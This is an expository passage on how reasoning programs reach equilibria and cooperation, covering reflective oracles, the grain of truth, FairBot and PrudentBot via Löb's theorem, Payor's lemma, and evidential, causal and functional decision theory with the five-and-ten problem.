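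Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds for any game with finitely many players and options. If all the players choose in this way, their choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their questions follow its rules. Conversely, for every equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads the players to it.

Some games have several equilibria. Suppose two people meet in a corridor, and each can keep left or right. They pass if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they bump into each other. It is an equilibrium for both to keep left, for both to keep right, or for each to toss a fair coin. Which of these happens depends on the oracle.

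### Why such an oracle exists

Nothing so far rules out a contradiction somewhere among the infinitely many questions. Fallenstein and colleagues exclude one by treating all the answers together as one enormous forecast. Imagine a table that gives a probability of "yes" for every question and a probability of returning 1 for every program. The following steps turn it into a new table:

1. For each program, take the first step of its computation and use the old table's probability for the program as it stands after that step. If the step is a coin toss or a question to the oracle, average over the possible results.
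2. For each question, set the probability of "yes" to 1 if the old table puts the program's probability above p, and to 0 if it puts it below p. If they are equal, any value from 0 to 1 will do.

A table that both steps can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle. The steps sometimes permit a range of values, so the proof uses Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions. This theorem guarantees a fixed point if, among other conditions, the permitted values form a range without gaps.

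The rule about randomising closes a gap in the graph of the oracle's required chance of saying yes against the contrary program's chance of returning 1. The required chance is 0 when the program's chance is below 1/2 and 1 when it is above 1/2. Allowing any value at exactly 1/2 joins these two pieces with a vertical line. The program's behaviour is a straight line sloping down from one corner of the plot to the other, and it crosses the graph at this vertical line, where it would otherwise pass through the gap.

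The proof doesn't show how to find the table. For a finite set of programs that make a limited number of oracle calls, all about programs in the set, Fallenstein and colleagues also construct a game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers. Any method for finding Nash equilibria can therefore be used to find an oracle for that set.

### Weaker than a solution to the halting problem

An oracle that answers questions about every program need not reveal which programs finish. Suppose a program M runs another program N and returns 1 if N ever finishes. If N finishes, the oracle must answer yes when asked whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2. If N runs forever, M never returns anything, and the oracle may still answer yes.

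Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, prove that no program can solve the halting problem by consulting a reflective oracle, whatever questions it asks, if it has to work with every such oracle.

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle, because a single question to one is enough to solve the consistent guessing problem, which no ordinary program can solve. A program that could compute the oracle's probability of answering yes to within a quarter could also solve that problem.

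Leike and colleagues show that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. At stage k, their algorithm considers tables for the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs each program for k steps to check whether any entry is already wrong. If a table passes, the algorithm looks for a finer table that extends it, and if no extension passes, it backtracks. Each stage has finitely many tables, so every entry eventually settles.

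No one can tell when that has happened, because a program that has run for a billion steps may return something at the next one. For the same reason, the limit-computable probabilities over Peano arithmetic (PA) are unusable when an answer is needed by a deadline. Leike and colleagues' result shows that approximations exist. They think it suggests that practical methods can follow, but without any bound on the error, it is weak evidence for that.

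### Two learners who misunderstand each other

So far the players have known each other's programs. Usually a player has to learn how the other behaves by watching it play, and an ordinary Bayesian may never learn this if the other player is learning too.

Suppose Ann and Ben meet in the corridor every day. Each assumes that the other's choices are flips of a coin with unknown bias, updates on what the other did and keeps to the side the other seems more likely to choose. Ann begins as if she had already seen Ben keep left one and a half times and right once, so she gives "left" a probability of 60%. Ben begins with the two counts swapped.

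On the first day, Ann keeps left, Ben keeps right and they collide. Ann's totals are now 1.5 for left and 2 for right, so she keeps right the next day. Ben's totals have changed the other way, so he keeps left. On the third day they are back where they started, and the cycle repeats forever. They collide every day, even though each of them always expects to get past with a probability of more than 50%.

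Both update correctly by Bayes' rule, but Ann considers only coins as models of Ben. After 100 days, even the coin that fits best would have produced his perfectly regular pattern with a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. Her prior gives probability zero to Ben's actual program, which counts her moves and responds, so no amount of evidence can raise that probability.

Giving Ben's program even a little probability would help Ann greatly. Suppose her prior gives it 1 in 1,000. The program predicts Ben's moves perfectly, so the probability her prior assigns to his whole sequence of moves can never fall below 1 in 1,000. That probability is the product of the probabilities she gives his moves one by one, so it at least halves each time she gives his actual move 50% or less. Ten such moves would take it below 1 in 1,000, so there can be at most nine, however many times the two meet.

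A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the truth, including how the other players behave. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that play in an infinitely repeated game eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if every player's prior contains a grain of truth about the others and every player chooses the best response to their own beliefs.

### Why the prior usually leaves the other player out

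The condition is hard for two reasoners to satisfy at once, but Leike and colleagues give a small example in which it holds. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the only strategies either player considers are to cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and to defect from then on. The chosen round can be "never". Whatever a player believes about the other's chosen round, the best response is another strategy of the same kind, so two Bayesian players can each give positive probability to the strategy the other uses.

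Once the set includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, it no longer contains the best response to the wider range of possibilities. Adding that response creates new possibilities that need responses of their own. Leike and colleagues say this is typical, because a Bayesian usually has to be more powerful than the environment she reasons about.

Two Bayesians who each give positive probability to every computable program would still be missing from each other's priors. Suppose a program could compute one Bayesian's predictions. Another program could then work out which move she thought less likely each round and make it, surprising her every time. But this second program is computable, so it is in her prior, and it can surprise her only a limited number of times. The contradiction shows that no program can compute her predictions, so she is not among the programs in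 the other Bayesian's prior.

A prior can't give positive probability to every strategy either, because there are uncountably many strategies and it can give positive probability to only countably many.

### A class that contains its own Bayesians

Leike and colleagues solve the problem by giving every program access to one shared reflective oracle. They assign a positive prior probability to each program that can flip coins and consult the oracle. This class includes every computable strategy. It also includes the Bayesians who reason about the class, because a program with the oracle can carry out both parts of a Bayesian's task.

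The first part is prediction, which means averaging over all the programs in the list. This is difficult with ordinary programs because some never produce a move, and nobody can identify all of them in advance. Even for these programs, the oracle gives the same complete probabilities to everyone who asks. Leike and colleagues show that a program with the oracle can then produce the Bayesian's predictions.

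The second part is choosing the best move. A program can calculate the expected value of each move to any accuracy, but if two moves have exactly equal values, more accuracy never reveals this, and a program that keeps calculating until it finds a difference will never stop. The oracle lets the program query which move is better and accept either answer in a tie. The players in matching pennies end up with exactly such a tie.

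The class also contains the program that checks the Bayesian's prediction and does the opposite, but it has to check by querying the oracle. Once she is more than 50% sure that she faces this program, she can't consider either move more likely. If she did, the program would be certain to make the other move, and she would have to expect that one instead. The only consistent outcome is that she gives each move a probability of 50% and the oracle's random answers determine the program's move.

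### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to discover what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with two Bayesians who play matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. Each could win every round by changing strategy. But both assign a very high prior probability to receiving nothing ever again if they depart from their routine, so they don't test this belief and can't learn that it is false.

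The remedy is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. This makes players try things that a strict Bayesian would avoid. Leike and colleagues show that if every player uses it over their class of hypotheses, the probability that a given player is within any chosen margin of the best response tends to 1. The players needn't know the game, or even that there are other players. The drawback is that a player sometimes does what she thinks is probably a mistake. Where one wrong move does permanent damage, the Bayesian's caution may be wiser.

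### The later proof for Bayesian players

The 2016 paper also claimed that ordinary Bayesians who know the game would satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, say that it neither stated nor proved this part fully correctly. They construct the missing class of strategies and give a proof. It requires the following:

- The same game is repeated for ever, with payoffs that a program can compute from each round's moves.
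- Every player sees all the moves and knows their own payoffs, though not necessarily anyone else's.
- Every player treats the others' strategies as independent of one another.
- Every player's prior covers all strategies that a program with the shared oracle can follow, and every player responds to it as well as possible.

For any margin of error, there is then almost certainly a time after which the players behave almost as they would in an approximate equilibrium. They need not know that their opponents are Bayesians, which was thought necessary in the 2016 paper. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes. It also covers only what the players actually do, so they may still be quite wrong about how the others would react in situations that never arise.

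Earlier theorems had suggested that nothing like this was possible. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that, in many games, no class of strategies can have all four of a set of attractive properties. One property is that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy whose every move is one the randomising strategy would make with at least some minimum probability. The oracle class lacks this property. It contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about the tth program on the list and then does the opposite of what that program would do, so every deterministic strategy in the class disagrees with it at some point.

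Foster and Young raised a different objection in 2001. Rational players randomise only when two moves have exactly equal value. If tiny random amounts are added to the payoffs, exact ties almost never occur, so the players don't randomise. In matching pennies, they then either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable, so payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also produce an exact tie, because it sets the probabilities of programs that never finish. The theorems therefore don't conflict, but the oracle has to set the players' beliefs very precisely, which makes the result less convincing as an account of how real players come to randomise.

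*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings.

### Why everyone would share one oracle

All these results assume that the players consult the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify. They point out that people have limited computing power, so any chain of "she thinks that I think" must stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one model of how it stops. But people's reasoning need not all stop in the same way. They suggest, more speculatively, that a shared oracle might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

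The corridor example shows why the assumption matters. Suppose Ann's oracle settles the question in favour of "left" and Ben's in favour of "right". Both oracles satisfy the rules, and each correctly describes a world in which everyone uses it, but Ann and Ben collide. Meeting repeatedly may not help them learn about each other, because a program that consults Ben's oracle may not be one that Ann could run with hers. His actual strategy may therefore again have probability zero in her prior.

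## Programs that search for proofs about one another

Programs that can read each other's code don't need a shared oracle. Each can look for a mathematical proof of what the other will do. Researchers have mostly studied this idea in the prisoner's dilemma, played once, between two programs that each receive the other's source code as input. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs:

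| A program's own choice | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting scores one point more whatever the other player does, so ordinary players both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. This argument assumes that one player's choice doesn't affect the other's, so it fails if each program's choice can depend on the other's code.

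In the 1980s, McAfee and Howard each described a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But if two people write the program slightly differently, their versions defect against each other.

A more flexible program would run the other program and copy what it does. Two such programs never finish when paired with each other, like the simulating players in matching pennies.

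### Two FairBots

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the other program cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

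Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so it might seem that both searches could fail. His proof uses Löb's theorem: for any sentence S, if PA proves "if S is provable in PA, then S", then PA proves S.

Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". Write □A for "PA proves A". PA can prove each of these lines:

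1. □A → B, and □B → A. This is how the two programs work.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both sentences is a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves both A and B, each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate. Neither author can do better by submitting another program, because the only higher payoff, 4, requires FairBot to cooperate with a program that defects.

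Löb's theorem has a short proof of its own. Suppose PA proves "if C is provable, then C". Gödel's methods allow us to write a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then C". PA can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then C" is also provable, because it is equivalent to L.
2. "L is provable" is provable too, since PA can check the proof of L.
3. Together these make C provable, and so, by the starting assumption, C is true.
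4. So if L is provable, then C. This is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L.
5. Since L is provable, C follows.

The self-reference in L replaces the endless chain of simulations with one finite proof. The argument about FairBots depends only on what the programs do, so it also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues show that the two FairBots can also use different proof systems, provided that both include a common system in which the argument works.

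### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 points when it could have had 4. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real fault. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate into something much worse but doesn't. Nobody thinks this gives a person with a cold a reason to infect their friends.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove two things:

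- PA proves that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the other program defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and no program can exploit it.

The second test needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if it fails to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that one, and FairBot would cooperate. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that FairBot defects. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would no longer cooperate with copies of itself.

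PrudentBot also needs to check how the other program acts toward a third party. Suppose a program bases its choice only on proofs about how its opponent acts toward it. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with it. FairBot then passes the same tests as CooperateBot, so the program must cooperate with both.

No program can do as well as possible against every opponent, because someone can write an opponent that punishes any feature of its code. Barasz and colleagues give the example of an opponent that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

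### Probabilities before and after the proof

Consider someone who has read the code of two FairBots but hasn't found the Löbian proof. She might give each of them a 50% chance of cooperating and, knowing of no link, treat their choices as independent. Her probabilities change as she works out what the programs imply:

| Outcome | Assuming independence | After seeing that FairBot can't be exploited | After the Löbian proof |
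|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Only the first cooperates | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second cooperates | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 25% | 50% | 0 |

In the first column, she gives a 50% chance to the programs choosing differently, which is impossible if PA proves only truths. If she paid 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar when they choose differently, she would certainly lose the 50 cents.

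Better estimates for each program don't solve this. If she gives each a 90% chance of cooperating and assumes independence, she gives the two impossible outcomes a combined 18% chance. Under independence, she can give both outcomes zero probability only if she is certain that both programs cooperate or certain that both defect.

She can get from each column to the next by ordinary conditioning. In the middle column, seeing the first program cooperate raises her probability that the second cooperates from 50% to 100%, whereas under independence it would have stayed at 50%.

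The link remains if the programs behave partly at random. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that searches for a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. Otherwise it defects. The paper proves that, if the search limit is large enough, two copies of this program find the proof and both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. For q = 0.9, these probabilities are 80% and 81%.

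Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that such a proof exists and knows that the random choices are independent. Both copies run the same search, so either both find a proof or neither does. Each has a 45% chance of cooperating. The chance that both cooperate is 0.5 × 0.81, or 40.5%, twice the 20.25% that the observer would get by multiplying 45% by 45%. If the observer sees one copy cooperate, they learn that the proof exists, and the other's chance of cooperating rises to 90%. The observer can treat the two copies' choices as independent only after learning whether the proof exists.

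### Proofs short enough to find

FairBot as defined above runs forever if the proof it searches for doesn't exist, so a real version needs a limit, such as checking only proofs of up to k characters. The ordinary form of Löb's theorem gives no bound on the length of the proof it guarantees, so that proof might not fit within the limit.

Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem with limits on proof length in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Let p(k) be a claim about programs with limit k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k above some number, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. By the theorem, the system then proves p(k) for every sufficiently large k. In Critch and colleagues' statement of the theorem, f(k) must eventually stay above some fixed multiple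 of log k. They also assume that the work of expanding and checking a proof grows only in proportion to its length.

For the FairBots, f(k) is k itself, which grows much faster than the logarithm of k. The logarithm matters because a proof about programs with limit k has to include k, and the number of digits in k grows like its logarithm. A single general proof covers all large values of k, and applying it to a limit of a trillion characters means inserting a 13-digit number. Every sufficiently large limit therefore leaves enough room for the proof. The theorem doesn't give the limit needed in practice, and Critch and colleagues list finding such lengths as an open problem.

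Of about 100 computer science students and faculty asked what two FairBots would do against each other, around 95% guessed that the programs would defect. Most expected the search to fail because the proof would have to contain a proof about a proof, and so on without end.

Critch and colleagues also study a program that seems more generous, because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. If its proofs are limited to ten characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof is that short. But with a large limit, two copies of the program defect against each other. The bounded theorem applies to them as it does to FairBots, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so each finds a proof that the other will defect.

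A third program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will too". It cooperates with a FairBot and with a copy of itself, even though two copies might seem bound to wait for each other forever.

Other pairings were still unsolved in 2022. Critch and colleagues conjectured that a bounded FairBot would defect against the generous-looking program while that program cooperated, but they couldn't prove it. A proof would apparently have to show both that one program's search runs out and that the other program can't prove this. They also left open whether PrudentBot has a bounded version. Barasz and colleagues had said more confidently that all their theorems would hold for programs with suitable limits.

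Checking every possible text in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the search order. If both programs try the standard proof first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. This answers the objection about speed when the programmers expected each other's designs, but a program that meets an unfamiliar design still has to find a new proof.

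### Simulations that stop at random

Simulating the other program can also work if the simulation sometimes stops. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. He compares this to tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

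When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the length of the chain follows a geometric distribution:

- the probability of exactly n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ × ε;
- the average number of runs is 1/ε, counting the original;
- the average depth of simulation is 1/ε − 1.

If ε is 0.01, a chain has 100 runs on average, 99 of them simulations, and about a 0.7% chance of going beyond 500 runs. The last run always cooperates, and every earlier run copies that result, so both players cooperate with certainty.

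With the payoffs above, this is an equilibrium for any ε above 0 and up to 2/3. A program that always defects against the random simulator gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε, which beats the 3 points for cooperating only if ε is above 2/3. An author can't avoid this by writing a program that cooperates only when simulated, because the program receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game.

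The simulator is slightly less protected, since DefectBot exploits it with probability ε. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% makes exploitation ten times rarer but the simulations ten times longer.

Oesterheld later proved that the random simulator and FairBot cooperate with each other. If PA proves that the simulator cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and if FairBot cooperates, so does the simulator. So PA proves that if the simulator provably cooperates, it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the simulator cooperates, so both programs cooperate. PrudentBot, however, defects against the simulator because the simulator sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld fixes this by having PrudentBot accept a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot with high probability. For ε = 0.01, the required probability can be as high as 99%.

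Adding a third player can make the simulations run forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that a program that simulates both of the others starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is 0.01, that is 1.98 for each run, and the process has about a 99% chance of never ending. They solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers. Each program uses the stream to choose a depth before it starts, and then runs the others at smaller depths. This allows cooperation among any number of players, but it brings back shared randomness, one of the less realistic features of reflective oracles. They also prove that, without shared randomness, programs that work by simulation can't reach every outcome available to programs that compare each other's text.

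### When the code is hard to read

Proof search removes the dependence on the exact wording of a program's code, but it needs code that someone can reason about. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. Simulation avoids this problem because one can run a program without understanding it. Both methods require an accurate copy of the program that will actually play. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial, and they answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that intelligent, rational players will cooperate.

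Critch and colleagues reply that ordinary equilibrium theory already assumes that players somehow know each other's strategies, and that whatever gives them this knowledge could often let them reveal binding commitments too. They suggest that companies or governments could use the same reasoning after inspecting each other's rules, and that the reasoning might work with imperfect knowledge, as it does for the programs that cooperate with probability q. But those programs have each other's complete code and are uncertain only about random choices, so the theorem doesn't cover a player who suspects that the code is fake.

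*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile, especially in a general method that chooses actions by searching for proofs of their consequences. Someone who is almost sure that both PA and PA+1 are reliable shouldn't care much which one a program uses, yet the choice can decide whether the programs cooperate, as in PrudentBot's second test. This sensitivity to logical strength seems a stronger objection than the length of the search, because a faster computer doesn't remove it.

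### Replacing proof with high probability

Löb's theorem fails when "provable" is replaced with "highly probable", so this change can't be used to make these arguments less fragile. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 1% chance. He can be certain of the statement "if I give rain at least a 90% chance, it will rain", because he knows the first part is false. A probabilistic Löb's theorem would then require him to expect rain. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes the loss of Löbian cooperation as a drawback of moving from proofs to probabilistic methods such as reflective oracles.

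The most promising replacement is Payor's lemma. It says that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) sets out the proof, which needs no self-referring sentence like L:

1. x → (□x → x), which is true by truth table.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because PA has just proved line 4.
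6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Now let □x mean "every player gives x a probability of at least 90%". Line 2 still holds for coherent players, because x can't be more probable than something it implies. Line 5 holds if the players recognise line 4 as a theorem, and PA can verify that they do. The proof of Löb's theorem is harder to adapt because its third step combines two separate beliefs. If each has a probability of 90%, their joint consequence is only guaranteed a probability of at least 80%.

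To use the lemma, let x be "everyone cooperates". Each program cooperates if it is at least 90% sure of the following: if everyone is at least 90% sure that all will cooperate, then all will cooperate. When every program follows this rule, line 3 is true by design, and the lemma implies that they all cooperate.

It isn't yet clear how far this extends. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* proves a probabilistic version of the lemma, but its author had not confirmed that the assumptions were reasonable and called the theorem very limited evidence for the wider conjecture. As of May 2026, the wiki entry *Payor's Lemma* still described a probabilistic generalisation as only a possibility. The lemma's usual rules give every theorem probability 1, which no program can do, though the argument above needs the players to recognise only one short theorem. The cooperation rule also requires the outcome that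 counts as cooperating to be specified in advance. *Comparing Payor & Löb* looks for a general way for a program to choose this outcome itself, but doesn't find one that works with probabilities.

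## One's own choice as evidence about other programs

Payor's lemma helps programs whose programmers have already specified which outcome to aim for. A program that has to decide for itself must compare what would happen if it cooperated or defected. When the other player is nearly a copy of the program, the program's own choice is evidence about what the other player will do.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

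Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Whichever move the first player makes, the near-copy makes the same move with probability m. The first player's expected scores are then:

- for cooperating, 3 × m + 0 × (1 − m) = 3m;
- for defecting, 1 × m + 5 × (1 − m) = 5 − 4m.

Cooperating does better when m is above 5/7, or about 71%. If m is 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 points and defecting 1.4.

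Now suppose the first player treats the two moves as independent and assigns probability c to the other player cooperating. The expected payoff is 3c points for cooperating and 1 + 4c points for defecting, so defecting is better by 1 + c points whatever the value of c.

A high rate of matching moves doesn't by itself make cooperation the better choice. Two unrelated players who each cooperate 90% of the time match 82% of the time. But the other player still cooperates 90% of the time when the first one defects, so defecting is worth 4.6 points and cooperating 2.7. The calculation with m applies only if the other player's move varies with the first player's.

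### Three ways to read the match

In evidential decision theory, a person chooses the action she would be most glad to learn she had taken. An evidential theorist therefore uses m without adjustment and cooperates when m is above 5/7.

The usual objection is that a correlation can come from a common cause that the choice can't change. Suppose a gene causes both a craving for cigarettes and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence that you have the gene, but quitting wouldn't remove it. Evidential theorists reply that the gene affects the choice only through the craving, so once you have noticed your craving, you learn nothing more about your genes from your decision. This defence works only for people who know their own inclinations. It also doesn't weaken the case for cooperating with a near-copy, because a program can know all its inclinations and still not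 know the result of the calculation it shares with the copy.

A causal decision theorist considers only what her choice would cause. The high value of m reflects how the two programs came to be alike, and her choice now cannot change the other program, so she uses c and defects. The objection is that two copies who reason this way get 1 point each, while two copies who follow evidential decision theory get 3 each. Even she would make the program cooperate if she could choose it before anyone copied it, because that choice would affect both players. She can answer that a disposition to cooperate is rewarded in this game, but that she has no reason to act on it once the programs are running, because defecting then earns her one or two points more whatever the other program does.

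Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, treats a decision as the output of a calculation that several programs may share. A follower of the theory asks how much of m comes from shared calculation. Suppose the near-copy runs the same calculation with probability s and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Then m is s + (1 − s)/2, and cooperating is the better choice if s is above 3/7 (about 43%). If m were high only because both players had taken the same mood-altering drug, a follower of the theory would ignore the correlation and defect.

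It is hard to say what would have happened if a deterministic program had given an output that it doesn't give. Meulemans and colleagues note that nobody yet has a mathematical definition of such logical counterfactuals. It is also unclear when two programs that differ by a few lines run "the same" calculation. The lack of a definition seems the most serious of the three objections, because a programmer can't implement the theory without one.

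### When a reasoner can predict itself

Evidential decision theory has a problem with definitions too. The probability that the other player cooperates, given that I do, is

P(we both cooperate) / P(I cooperate)

If I am already certain that I will defect, this is 0/0, which has no value.

Allowing a small chance of a mistake makes it possible to calculate the expected score from cooperating, but the result depends on what causes the mistakes. Suppose two exact copies are both going to defect, except that each has a 0.1% chance of cooperating by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, a copy that finds itself cooperating should still expect the other to defect. Its expected score is then 0.003 points for cooperating and 1.004 for defecting. If a single fault would affect both copies, the scores are 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Making mistakes rarer doesn't bring the two expected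 scores for cooperating closer together, so a program can be almost certain that both copies will defect without knowing what to expect if it cooperates.

### The five-and-ten problem

Proofs make this worse. Demski and Garrabrant, in their survey of embedded agency, describe a program that has to take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note and wants as much money as possible. Let A be the note it takes and U the number of dollars it ends up with. The program knows its own code and the code of its very simple world, where U always equals A. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) of sentences of this form:

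(if A = 5, then U = x) and (if A = 10, then U = y)

If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

This looks like a sensible design, but the program takes the five. Let S be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof. The program finds it and takes the five, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The program then has five dollars, so the first half of S is true.
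3. The program doesn't take the ten, so the second half of S is true as well, because an "if … then" sentence with a false first part is true.
4. So if S is provable, S is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The program therefore does find a proof of S. Löb's theorem also lets two FairBots cooperate, but here it costs the program five dollars.

PA has proved nothing false. It also proves "if A = 10, then U = 10", and even "if A = 10, then U = 1,000,000", since the program never takes the ten. The mistake is to read such a sentence as describing what would happen if the program took the ten. Limiting proof length doesn't remove the problem if the limit is large, because Löb's theorem has a bounded version.

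One fix is to have the program occasionally pick a note at random. Both actions then have positive probability, and the program soon finds that the ten-dollar note is worth more. However, random actions can do damage in other settings, and their results may differ from those of actions the program chooses. If two copies explore independently, each finds that when it cooperates, the other usually defects, as with the independent slips.

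Another repair is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the program looks for a proof that it won't take a particular note. If it finds one, it takes that note. If PA is consistent, it can't prove that the program won't take the ten, because the program would find the proof and take the ten. This blocks the first step of the argument above, because PA can no longer prove that the program takes the five if S is provable. To do so, it would have to prove that the new rule doesn't apply first, and it can't.

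The rule works perfectly only for a program that can tell when no such proof exists, which requires an unlimited search. If its searches are limited, the program must search further for proofs that predict its own action than for proofs about consequences, because a proof of S leads to a slightly longer proof that the program won't take the ten. The program must be able to find that second proof.

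The program could also avoid "if" sentences by putting each possible action into the world's code and calculating the result. This is easy when the choice is between two banknotes. Against a near-copy, the program has to identify which parts of the world's code depend on its decision. It defects, as causal decision theory recommends, if it changes only its own move, and cooperates if it changes the copy's move too. No program can decide in general whether two programs always give the same output, so finding every place to make the change can be impossible.

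### Agents with beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues keep conditional probabilities and make the agent unsure of what program it is running. Each of its hypotheses is a "universe", which gives probabilities for everything the agent will do as well as everything it will observe. An ordinary Bayesian agent updates its beliefs about the world only on observations. This one also updates on its own actions:

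new weight of a universe ∝ old weight × probability that universe gave to the action

For each possible action, the agent makes this update as if it had taken that action and predicts what it would observe next. It then picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. If universes containing similar agents have enough weight, imagining that it cooperates makes the agent expect others to cooperate too.

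Every action must have positive probability in every situation, a condition that Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy it.

In the main example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself. Otherwise, it assumes that the two programs were drawn independently from the same list. Cooperating gains a point against a copy and loses a point against an unrelated program, so an agent cooperates once it is more than 50% sure that it faces a copy.

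Suppose α is 5%, so the odds that the opponent is a copy start at 1 to 19 and both agents defect. Suppose a program from the list has a 50% chance of defecting in the first round, and the same chance in each later round if both players have defected so far. Each round of mutual defection then doubles the odds of a copy, because a program from the list would have defected only half the time. After five rounds the odds are 32 to 19, or about 63%, and both agents cooperate in the sixth. They switch together because they do the same calculation, and they cooperate from then on.

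This uses the same reasoning as the case of ten matching results, where agreement was evidence of copying. But if programs that always defect make up 10% of the list by weight, mutual defection can never multiply the odds by more than 10. The odds then stay below 10 to 19, so two identical agents defect forever.

The outcome therefore depends on α. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large value on grounds of simplicity, since describing two copies of a program takes about half as much text as describing two different programs of the same complexity. They prove that a prior favouring short programs always links an agent's own behaviour to its environment. This is a good reason to expect some link, but it doesn't determine how strong it should be. Each different program the other player might be running has a small probability, but there are a great many of them, and their combined probability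 may exceed that of the copy.

### What the theory proves and leaves open

The paper's main results concern what happens in the long run:

- If the prior contains a grain of truth, the agent's predictions of its own actions and everyone else's converge to the true probabilities.
- In a repeated game where players see every move and know their own payoffs, play approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium". Each player does what is best given beliefs that match everything that actually happens.
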